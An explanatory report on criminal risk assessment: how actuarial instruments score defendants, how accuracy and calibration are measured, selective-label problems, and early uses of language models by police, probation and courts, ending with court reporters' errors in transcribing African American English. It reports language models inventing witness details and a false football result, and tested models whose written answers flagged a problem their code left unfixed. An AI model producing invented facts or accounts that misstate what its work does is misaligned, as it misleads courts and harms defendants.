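# Language models in criminal risk assessment and their influence on judges

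## Risk assessment in criminal courts and the tasks given to language models

Criminal courts often base decisions about people on what they might do next. A judge who releases a defendant before trial risks that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, and a parole board takes a similar risk when it releases a prisoner. Many courts use a risk assessment instrument, a fixed procedure that turns facts about a defendant into an estimate of the chance of future rearrest, missed hearings or violence. In a 2019 survey, close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one before trial, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

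Most of these instruments are simple sums, though people often call them AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, found that most instruments in use rest on older statistical methods, not machine learning. A language model, by contrast, is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions, summarise and draft. Police, probation services and courts have begun to use language models in work on the same decisions, mostly for reading and writing. There is no public record of any court scoring defendants with a general-purpose language model.

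### The three decisions

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home to wait for trial and, if so, on what conditions. These range from a reminder of the court date to monthly check-ins, a curfew or an electronic tag. The defendant has not been convicted of the charge, and the risk in question is only that they will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends.

At sentencing, guilt is settled and the judge chooses a penalty, such as prison or a sentence served in the community. The judge weighs risk against other aims, including punishment and deterrence, and usually receives the risk estimate in a report written by someone else. In England and Wales, probation staff prepare a pre-sentence report that includes a risk assessment (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, 2026). In Michigan, the report on the defendant includes the results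 of COMPAS, a commercial instrument described below (Michigan Department of Corrections, *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report*, 2017).

The last decision is parole, when a board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of the sentence outside prison, under supervision. The board considers whether the person would reoffend or break the conditions of release. A mistake in an earlier assessment can affect decisions made after the hearing it was written for. In England and Wales, for example, staff who choose what category of prison to send someone to may draw on the assessment that probation wrote for the sentencing court.

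### How an actuarial instrument works

An actuarial instrument adds up facts such as age and prior convictions, using weights set in advance. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed one such instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for pretrial decisions, and its whole scoring system is public. The PSA uses nine facts to predict three outcomes: a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent offence.

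Under Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff may use only administrative records of adult criminal and court history when scoring a person. They may not use juvenile history or anything the person says in an interview. If the state or national criminal history database is down, they do not score the person.

*Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026), a sample report from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, gives the facts for an imaginary 41-year-old arrested for trespass and theft. The points below come from the tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. A dash means the fact does not count towards that outcome.

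| Fact | Answer | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 23 or older | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
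| Missed hearings, past two years | None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Missed hearings, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | **1** | **3** | **1** |

A conversion table then turns the totals into scores from 1 to 6. One point for missed hearings becomes a score of 2, and three points for new arrests become a score of 3. For violence, the instrument reports only a yes-or-no flag, which requires four points, so this person is not flagged. According to the Montana report, a person with these results is 90% likely to appear in court, 75% likely to avoid any new arrest, and 96% likely to avoid a violent one.

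Anyone with the tables can redo this sum, so a defence lawyer can check it for errors. If a clerk had wrongly recorded another pending charge, the new-arrest total would rise from three points to six and the score from 3 to 4, and the lawyer could point to the exact line that was wrong.

The last step, turning scores into a recommendation, is set by local policy. Each jurisdiction draws up a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision, and in the Montana example the result is "Pretrial Monitoring Level 1, Passive". The grid does not include detention because, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the law determines who is eligible for detention, and the grid applies only once a judge has decided on release. The judge is also meant to weigh the seriousness of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and the person's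 life circumstances. The charge needs to be considered separately because someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low.

The same score can also correspond to different probabilities in different places. *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County in California, gives the Montana scores an 85% chance of appearing in court, compared with 90% in Montana, and a 78% chance of staying arrest-free, compared with 75% in Montana. Even at 6, the highest new-arrest score, the Calaveras grid gives a 47% chance of no new arrest.

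Two other instruments come up throughout the research. One is COMPAS, which belongs to Equivant (formerly Northpointe) and is best known for a dispute over its error rates for Black and white defendants. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance lists 137 items for it, covering criminal history, family, work, friends and attitudes. Equivant discloses little about the calculation, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstruction attempts that suggest it is also a weighted sum.

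The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) dates from 1995 and requires an interview of 30 to 45 minutes, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)*. Its publisher, MHS, says that it has 54 items and helps predict parole outcomes and reoffending. The Colorado Department of Public Safety (2008) reported that an LSI score of 15 corresponded to a 25% chance of reoffending within a year. The state's probation service and prison department used different cutoffs, so probation classified that score as low risk and the prison department classified it as medium.

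### How to measure whether the scores are any good

In a hypothetical example, a court releases 100 defendants, 40 labelled high risk and 60 labelled low risk, and checks their arrest records a year later.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Labelled low risk | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of the group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 30%. The **false positive rate** is the share of people labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend, here 20 out of 70, or 29%. The **false negative rate** is the share labelled low risk among those who did reoffend, here 10 out of 30, or 33%. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with another figure in the table, the share of high-risk defendants who had no new arrest, which is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Arguments about fairness often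 depend on which of these two figures someone means.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a tool predicts reoffending. The labels in the table are right for 70 people out of 100, but labelling everyone low risk would also be right for 70. This problem gets worse as the outcome becomes rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

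Error rates also depend on the cut-off between low and high risk. If the court lowers it, more people who would not have reoffended are labelled high-risk, and fewer reoffenders are labelled low-risk. Statistics alone cannot determine the right cut-off, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Researchers therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on one cut-off. The **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The reoffender has the higher label in 20 × 50 = 1,000 of them, and the labels tie in 900. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is 1,450 / 2,100, or 0.69.

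The instruments courts use perform at roughly that level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For instruments used in sentencing, they give a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The scores these instruments produce are informative, but they still misclassify many people.

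AUC measures only ranking. If an instrument halved every probability it reported, its AUC would stay the same, but its numbers would all be wrong. **Calibration** is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of people given a 30% risk, about 30% reoffend. The labels in the table would be calibrated if "high" came with a stated risk of 50% and "low" with 17%. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) checked both ranking and calibration for the probation version of COMPAS. It found an AUC of 0.71 and a close match between expected and actual rearrest rates, with new arrests in 16.9% of low-risk, 32.7% of medium-risk and 53.8% of high-risk cases. Few validation studies report calibration, which is a problem for a judge who has to act on a stated percentage.

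### What changes with a language model

The PSA uses only nine answers, while a language model can take in the whole case file, including police reports, interview notes, letters and earlier rulings. Nobody has to decide beforehand which facts count or how much weight to give them, and the model can produce a number, a category or several paragraphs of reasons.

There is a decent argument for trying a language model on the full case file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write an instrument's prediction as f(X), where X is the set of recorded facts, and the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is information about the case that is missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. They find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods on short lists of facts like age and criminal history, and note that its gains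 are largest on rich material such as text. A model given the full file would have access to some of U, but also to a fair amount of noise, because the file contains the tone, guesses and errors of whoever wrote it.

A drawback of using a language model is that nobody can recalculate its risk score. Each point on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) traces back to an entry in a record, but a language model has no published table of weights for the risk factors. Its answer can also change with the wording of the request, and the reasons it writes may not be what produced the number.

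Estimating risk is one of four jobs a language model might do in a criminal case. It might also summarise or analyse a file, for example by condensing a long record or setting out the arguments on a motion. It might help transcribe speech, since some transcription systems use a language model to correct their raw output. Or it might draft orders and rulings for a judge to edit.

These tasks need different checks. A risk estimate can be checked against whether the person misses the hearing. Calder and colleagues observe that a summary has no agreed right answer to compare against, and that judgements of its quality can be highly subjective. The tasks also overlap. If a probation officer uses a model's summary to fill in a risk form, the model has influenced the score even though nobody asked it for one.

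### How early in a case the models come in

Much of the text in a court file comes from the police. Calder and colleagues divide a criminal case in England and Wales into eight stages: community policing, intelligence, investigation, charging, trial or guilty plea, sentencing, prison and parole, and probation. They list 15 tasks that police forces could hand to language models within five years, some of which are already being tested. All 15 fall in the first four stages, before a case reaches a judge.

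Eight of the tasks are investigative, including transcribing and translating interviews, turning a transcript into a chronological witness statement, and listing the legal points that a statement leaves unproven. Another five are intelligence tasks, including summarising reports and searching video. The only task at the charging stage is writing the police report that summarises the case. If the defendant pleads guilty, that report becomes the basis of the prosecution's case, so a model's summary could reach the sentencing court without being tested at trial.

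In one of the investigation tasks, a model would use a witness interview to fill in a risk assessment form, such as the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment. Calder and colleagues warn that the model could skew the scores or shift the emphasis according to the offender's protected characteristics, such as race or sex. They say that overestimating the risk could help send someone to prison who should not go, while underestimating it could put a dangerous person back in the community.

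This is one of 17 risks that they sort into four categories: a tool's outputs, its inputs, its evaluation and its engineering. Far more of the risks concern outputs than any other category. Some of the examples are real. Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool called ADA that writes witness statements from interviews, and one statement described a woman as having "average height and brown hair" when nobody had described her. Even after such a sentence is corrected, the draft should still go on the list of unused material, where the defence can find it and suggest that the witness changed their story. In another case, West Midlands Police relied on a false result about a football match in the intelligence behind a ban on visiting fans. Its chief constable later traced the result to Microsoft's Copilot.

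Most of the study's 42 examples are hypothetical scenarios based on the law and on known weaknesses of language models. They are useful for working out what to look for in a file, but not for estimating how often such scenarios occur.

### What courts use now

The best evidence on scoring comes from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who looked for advanced machine learning in real use for criminal risk assessment and found only one case. Pennsylvania's parole board used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is not a language model. Their search was not exhaustive, and it covered mainly English-language studies from 2010 to 2025, most of them American. It would also miss undisclosed uses, such as a probation officer pasting a file into a chatbot.

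Courts are openly trying language models for research and drafting. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand, which combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a kind of law clerk. The contract is worth roughly $314,000, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool, primarily in civil cases, to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that gives seven civil and probate attorneys access, mostly to draft research memos.

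The Los Angeles contract already includes a plan for testing in the criminal division, and allows use there on motions to suppress evidence and motions by convicted people who want their case reopened. When Learned Hand asked Riverside officials which work was most laborious, they suggested death penalty petitions and parole revocation on the criminal side. A Los Angeles court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions judges have already decided, and that full implementation is months if not years away. But the contract permits testing on live cases, and neither court would say whether the parties know about it. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results as of May.

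England and Wales have gone further with transcription. In June 2026 the UK Government announced in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that every probation officer now has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations with offenders. It expects the tool to free up the equivalent of 18,750 days of staff time a year. Of the tools in use, this is the closest to risk assessment, because the probation service also writes the pre-sentence reports.

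The same announcement included plans for AI legal assistants in the Crown Court, which handles the more serious cases, to help legal professionals and staff with research and case analysis. Trials in controlled settings will come first. The Law Gazette reported that the ministry had not yet confirmed a start date or who would take part, and that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants the evaluations published. Judges also plan to use a separate tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings.

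In August 2026, a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate how AI led to errors in four criminal cases handled by Nevada County prosecutors (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*). Even a court that doesn't use language models can receive filings that contain their mistakes.

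## Choosing the outcome to predict and the records to learn from

An assessor needs to know what a risk score predicts before checking whether it is accurate. Courts care about future crime and about defendants who flee, but no database records either directly, so whoever builds a tool has to pick arrests, convictions or missed hearings as a stand-in. The records also come from the same courts the tool is meant to help, so past decisions about whom to release and supervise affect what a model can learn.

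### Rearrest, reconviction and missed hearings

An arrest requires only suspicion, so a count of rearrests includes some people who did nothing wrong. It also leaves out everyone who committed a crime without getting caught, and how many get caught depends partly on how hard the police look. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people on release, and 300 in each carry illegal drugs at some point in the year. If police catch 40% of them in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other, the rearrest rates are 12% and 3%, even though the same number of people carried drugs. A model trained on those arrests will give higher scores in the heavily policed area. An ordinary accuracy check will miss the problem, because it compares the scores with the same arrests.

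The distortion is worse for some offences than others. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, cite evidence that discretionary crimes, particularly drug possession, are policed unevenly. For violent crime, they cite comparisons with victim surveys which suggest that racial gaps in arrests reflect differences in offending more than differences in detection. This is one reason they predict arrests for violent felonies as well as arrests of any kind. But arrests for violent felonies are much rarer, so there are fewer cases to learn from.

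Reconviction requires stronger proof than rearrest. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, which uses a national database of convicted offenders, measures reoffending by convictions rather than arrests so that a wrongful arrest does not count. This is sensible, but courts can convict only people whom the police have caught. If convictions follow arrests at the same rate in both neighbourhoods, the fourfold gap remains. Convictions also miss crimes that prosecutors drop or cannot prove, and they can take a long time.

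Courts record missed hearings themselves, so policing affects these records less than it affects arrest records. But the same entry can describe a defendant who fled the state or one who forgot the date, and a judge might treat the two very differently.

The predicted outcome also has to be one that the law allows judges to consider. According to *Deterrence Effects*, a study of New York City's supervised release programme, state law allows the city's judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing when they decide bail, not public safety. A rearrest score would measure a risk that those judges may not consider. In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright describes a prediction of "pretrial misconduct" that combines rearrest with failure to appear. A judge who sees only a combined score can't tell whether the defendant is likely to miss a hearing and needs a text message reminder, or is likely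 to commit a burglary.

Policing also affects the inputs, because prior arrests and convictions are among the main facts that instruments use. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) sets three conditions for calling a rearrest tool unbiased: it leaves out race, it predicts about equally well for each racial group, and its other factors are not so closely tied to race that they act as proxies. However, Laqueur and Copus point out that if biased policing has inflated Black people's arrest records, a given record is weaker evidence of risk for them than for white people. A model that leaves out race will then tend to overstate Black people's risk.

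### The missing outcomes of detained people

Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants and releases 700, and police rearrest 140 of them within a year, a rate of 20%. The other 300 were in jail, so nobody knows how many of them would have been rearrested if released. Researchers call this gap **selective labels**. Any estimate of the rate for all 1,000 depends on what one assumes about the 300.

| Share of the 300 detained who would have been rearrested | Rearrests if all 1,000 were released | Rate |
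|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 14% |
| 20%, the same as those released | 200 | 20% |
| Half | 290 | 29% |
| All | 440 | 44% |

The court's data are equally consistent with every row. Training a model on the 700 released people amounts to assuming that detained people resemble released people with the same recorded facts.

This assumption is sometimes reasonable. If judges detained people for reasons that appear in the record, such as a pending charge, but still released some people with pending charges, a statistician can give those released people extra weight to stand in for the detained. It is harder to correct for decisions based on something the record lacks, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If such things do signal danger, the model will underestimate the risk of detained people. But the model may be more accurate than the judges were if they put too much weight on a defendant's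 nervous manner or haircut.

Selective labels affect the testing of a tool as well as its training. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system were collected under the decision system it is supposed to improve. A pretrial tool's AUC, for example, normally reflects its performance only on defendants whom judges released.

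### Why a judge's decision is not a prediction

Judges weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk, and may send someone to prison because the crime deserves it, even when they think the person is very unlikely to reoffend. Filling gaps in the outcome records by treating detention or a long sentence as evidence of high risk can therefore overstate the risk. Economists call this the **omitted payoff** problem because the decision serves goals that the predicted outcome leaves out.

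In a study of New York's parole board, Laqueur and Copus found that only about 1% of people released after a second-degree murder conviction were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. If a board keeps the first group in prison for longer, its decisions alone cannot show whether it misjudged the risk, thinks they have not yet served enough time, or fears the headlines if one of them kills again.

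A language model trained on past rulings would learn to imitate the mixture of risk, punishment and local habit in those rulings, so presenting its output as a risk estimate would be misleading.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed both problems using bail cases from New York City. They relied on the fact that some judges release far more people than others, even though the court assigns cases more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' cases include outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have detained.

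In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 98 miss a hearing. An algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and "detains" the 200 with the highest scores. If 60 of those 200 missed a hearing, then 75 of the remaining 700 did. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with 75 missed hearings instead of 98, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

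The comparison is valid only if cases are assigned to judges in a way that is close to random. It also provides no evidence about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained. The lenient judge may have chosen those 100 using information the algorithm lacked, so strictly speaking this is a test of a lenient judge plus an algorithm.

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed hearings, the outcome that New York judges are supposed to consider. Unlike the example above, the simulation releases some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar people who were released.

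Differences in leniency do not by themselves solve the omitted payoff problem, because a judge might accept more missed hearings in order to prevent violence or avoid jailing more Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. This rules out some of the most obvious alternative explanations for the judges' choices, but a judge could still have had a goal that nobody measured. The estimated gains are also an upper limit, because they assume that courts always follow the ranking.

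Later work on New York City supports a more modest version of the claim. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is good evidence that some judges could predict better, but it doesn't establish how many of the rest could.

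Other researchers have used the same random assignment of cases to judges to correct the predictions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used it to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all defendants of each race, including those whom judges had detained. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), they built algorithms that correct for the missing outcomes and were both more accurate and less discriminatory than conventional ones. Developers who have data on which judge heard each case should therefore address the problem.

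### How many prisoners New York could have paroled

Laqueur and Copus could not compare strict and lenient parole commissioners because they had no data on which commissioners heard each case. Even with that data, if the most lenient commissioner granted parole to, say, 40% of applicants, the comparison would have provided no direct evidence about the other 60%.

They trained a model to predict any arrest and any violent felony arrest within three years, using 91 facts about each of 4,168 men the board had released between 2012 and 2015. They then looked for ways to check its predictions for men the board had turned down.

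Some men denied parole had a second hearing before the end of 2015. If the board had first denied them for damning reasons that the data didn't record, it should have released fewer of them at the second hearing than a model of its decisions predicted. It released slightly more, 24% against a predicted 20%. This is weak evidence against such unrecorded reasons, since people can change in the two years between hearings.

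A stronger check used 6,784 men whom the board had refused to release but who later left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted arrests of any kind well. It predicted that 9% of the men would be arrested for a violent crime, but 11.7% were, about 30% more than predicted. The men typically left about nine months after their last hearing, so their risk had little time to change.

The last check used a change in policy in 2017, when the board's release rate rose to 31% from about 20% in the earlier period, with no obvious change in who was applying. The model predicted that 15% of the men released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the extra men released under the new policy account for the whole gap, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted. The predicted rate of violent arrests, 3%, matched the actual rate.

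Overall, the model seems to underestimate the risk of men denied parole, but not drastically. Laqueur and Copus therefore gave a range of estimates, assuming at the extreme that these men were twice as risky as predicted.

| | Actual, 2015 | If predictions are right | If men denied parole are twice as risky as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest release rate without raising arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |
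| Any arrest, with the same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, with the same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The top row is easy to misread because the arrest rate is a share of the people released, so releasing more people at the same arrest rate means more arrests. Out of 1,000 applicants, releasing 200 at a 33% arrest rate means 66 people arrested, while releasing 490 means about 162. Some of those arrests would have happened later anyway, once sentences ran out. The lower rows are less ambiguous. Even on the pessimistic assumption, the board could have released the same number of people and roughly halved the arrest rates.

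Laqueur and Copus do not recommend using their model to decide parole. They can't tell whether the board predicted badly or had other goals, and New York law lets the board consider more than risk. Their results show how far the board's decisions were from a ranking by risk. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose of parole.

### Risk without intervention

Even released defendants can have misleading outcomes if the court helped them. In New York City's supervised release programme, defendants check in regularly with a social worker and receive reminders of court dates. If the programme works, someone who would have missed a hearing attends it and looks reliable in the record. A model trained on such records may give similar people a low risk score, and a judge may then decide they don't need the programme.

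Here the judge needs a score for the risk of a missed hearing if the court does not intervene. In statistical notation, this risk is E[Y(0) | X], where X is the recorded facts about the defendant and Y(0) is the outcome without intervention. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever the court did.

The observed rate of an outcome can differ a lot from the rate that would occur if everyone received the same decision. In child-welfare data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff open an investigation for about half of the children reported, and about 25% of all reported children are reported again within six months. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), Zhang and Coston report an estimated rate of 30% if staff investigated nobody and 20% if they investigated everyone.

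The simplest fix is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention. With T = 0 for those people, the reasoning is:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision to intervene was unrelated to what would have happened to them without the intervention. The second holds because, for a person who received no intervention, the recorded outcome is the outcome without intervention. The method also needs overlap, meaning that some people of every relevant kind did not receive the intervention.

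For bail, if the intervention is detention, predicting what would happen without it means training on released defendants. This brings back the selective labels problem, because outcomes are observed only for people judges chose to release. If judges detained people because of something missing from the file, released defendants with similar files are not a reliable guide to how the detained would have behaved. If judges almost never release people facing a certain charge, there are too few cases to learn from, and any score for such a person is an extrapolation.

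### Do language models handle this correctly?

If a court or vendor asks a language model to write the code for a risk tool, the model will make many of these choices, and people may not correct them. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on prediction tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Each prompt described the data, showed ten sample rows and asked for Python code. The code had to estimate what would happen without an investigation, a care programme or job training. Some prompts gave no further help, while others explained in everyday language how decisions affect outcomes, or spelled out the target, the assumption and the method. The researchers sent each prompt 30 times per model and dataset,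 and had Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 11 models tested, grade the code. Its grades almost always matched those of a human author on the main question, which was whether the code estimated the right thing.

| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models tested in August 2026, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The same six, setting explained in plain language | 51% | 57% | 51% |
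| The same six, full instructions | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Five newer models tested in September 2026, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| The same five, setting explained in plain language | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The same five, full instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can do this correctly, but often don't unless someone tells them about the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got child welfare right in 24 of 30 unprompted attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three newer models in 3 of 90 combined. The high employment scores may partly reflect familiarity, since the employment dataset is famous in research on this problem.

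In 57% of the newer models' unprompted child-welfare answers, the text acknowledged the problem but the code did not fix it. Most of those answers included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. The warning helps only if it reaches the people using the scores, and a probation officer who is shown only the score would not see it.

Good code can also rest on unstated assumptions. When instructed to train only on people who had not received the intervention, the newer models nearly always did, but only 21% of their answers named any assumption the method requires. In a courthouse, someone would have to ask whether judges had acted on information outside the file, and the model's answer would usually not mention the need to.

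Zhang and Coston did not test bail or any other criminal case. They used mostly synthetic records and never ran the code, so their percentages are not success rates for court tools. The same problem arises in court records, because detention, supervision and reminders all change what gets recorded. Explaining this in the prompt would probably help there too, but it cannot supply outcomes for people whom judges never released.

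The same ambiguity arises when someone asks a language model directly for a defendant's risk instead of using code to estimate it. "How likely is this person to miss court?" could mean with or without reminders, so whoever writes the prompt has to specify which.

### What an assessor should find in writing

The documentation should define the outcome precisely enough for someone else to count it. "Recidivism" is too vague. A usable definition specifies whether the event is an arrest, a charge or a conviction, which offences count, and whether the score combines rearrest with missed hearings. It should also include what the court is assumed to do in the meantime, such as releasing the defendant without conditions.

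The definition of the outcome should give the time window, because arrest rates are higher over longer windows. In the New York parole data, 17.6% of those released in 2017 were arrested within one year, while about 31% of the 2012–2015 group were arrested within three. If the window for pretrial cases runs until the case ends, defendants in slow courts have more time to be rearrested, and a model may wrongly rate them as more dangerous.

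An assessor should also be able to see which records the developer used, from which place and years, and how the developer handled cases without outcomes. Laqueur and Copus studied only Black, Hispanic and white men, and trained their model on people released when the parole board granted parole about a fifth of the time. By 2018 the board was granting parole more than twice as often, so the mix of people leaving prison had changed. If the developer coded detained people as "not rearrested", the model learns to associate detention with a low risk of rearrest. Zhang and Coston advise checking the code for this, and for which columns serve as the outcome, the inputs and the past decision.

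Finally, someone has to choose the threshold at which a probability becomes "high risk", which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a normative choice rather than an empirical one. Suppose a court detains everyone above the threshold and considers releasing someone who reoffends k times as bad as detaining someone who would not have reoffended. If p is the probability of reoffending, detention does less expected harm than release when k × p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1 / (1 + k).

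If a wrongful release and a wrongful detention are equally bad, the threshold for detention is 50%. It falls to 20% if a wrongful release is four times as bad, and rises to 67% if a wrongful detention is twice as bad. On the Calaveras County grid, the highest score corresponds to a 53% chance of a new arrest, so only people with that score would meet a 50% threshold and nobody would meet a 67% threshold.

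The cutoff between risk levels can matter a great deal. Albright describes how Kentucky added recommendations to the risk predictions that its judges already had. Starting in June 2011, a new policy recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. An assessor should be able to find out who set such a cutoff and how they weighed the risk of rating defendants too high against the risk of rating them too low.

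## Checking how defendants' speech was transcribed and rewritten

A court reporter, police officer or speech recognition system has usually transcribed the speech in a case file before a language model reads it. An officer or another program may also have tidied the transcript or condensed it into a statement. The model treats any mistakes they made as something the defendant said.

Some defendants face more of these mistakes than others. The best evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak. *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety* (King, 2024) points out that some Black Americans don't speak it and that its speakers include people who aren't Black.

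### A few rules of the grammar

AAE uses verb forms to express some meanings that Standardized American English (SAE) expresses with adverbs. The **habitual "be"** in "He be working" means that he usually works, whether or not he is working now. "He working", with no "is", means that he is working now. Linguists call the missing "is" or "are" an **absent copula**. Speakers can generally drop the verb only in the present tense, and only where SAE allows a contraction such as "he's".

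**Stressed "been"**, which linguists often write as BEEN, indicates that something began long ago and is still true. "She BEEN married" means that she married long ago and is still married. Someone who knows only SAE may think the marriage is over.

Sentences like this one, which look like SAE but mean something else, are called camouflage constructions. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) gives several that could matter a lot in a criminal case.

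| What the speaker says | What it means | What an SAE reader may understand |
|---|---|---|
| They was tryna arrest me, but they didn't | They were going to arrest me, but didn't | They tried to arrest me and failed |
| Don't nobody say nothing to them | Nobody says anything to them | Do not say anything to them |
| We had went to the store when I got a text | I got a text while we were at the store | We had been to the store and come back when I got a text |

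The first misreading hints at resisting arrest, the second sounds like an order to keep quiet, and the third places the speaker elsewhere when the text arrived. All three can happen even when every word is transcribed correctly.

Judges make these mistakes too. In *United States v. Arnold*, a 2007 federal appeal, the court had to interpret the words "he finna shoot me", where "finna" means "about to". A dissenting judge wrote that without an "is" or "was", choosing between past and present was guesswork. But AAE drops "is" and not "was", so the words meant "he is about to shoot me".

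### How accurately court reporters transcribe AAE

Court reporters type the official record of hearings and depositions. Jones and colleagues tested 27 of them in Philadelphia, about a third of the city's official pool. Nine AAE speakers recorded everyday sentences, and each court reporter heard 83 of these twice in a quiet room. The reporters transcribed the sentences on stenotype machines, with unlimited time to revise, and were also asked to paraphrase each one in "classroom" English.

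Pennsylvania requires court reporters to be certified at 95% accuracy or better. In this test, they transcribed an average of 82.9% of words and 59.5% of sentences correctly. The best reporter got 77% of sentences right and the worst got 18%. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what happened, when or where it happened, or whether the sentence was a statement, a question or a denial. The reporters correctly paraphrased 33% of the sentences.

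Some of the mistakes would be damaging in a case file. One court reporter heard "He don't be in this neighborhood", which means he isn't usually there, and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". Six reporters wrote "high school" instead of "hospital". Three turned a question about why a door was always locked into an accusation of lying. Others heard stressed "been" as the name "Ben".

These percentages can't be assumed to hold for ordinary transcripts. The researchers chose the sentences for their AAE grammar, played them without context, and had no matching SAE sentences for comparison. In court, a reporter can also interrupt a witness to ask for clarification. But the participants said they rarely do, and the recordings were clearer than most courtroom speech.

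The pilot study suggests that the sentences were easy enough to transcribe for people who know the dialect. Three Philadelphia lawyers who spoke AAE but had no stenography training transcribed 90% of the sentences correctly after hearing them once or twice. Four lawyers who did not speak it got 64% right. The gap is large, though three lawyers is a tiny sample.

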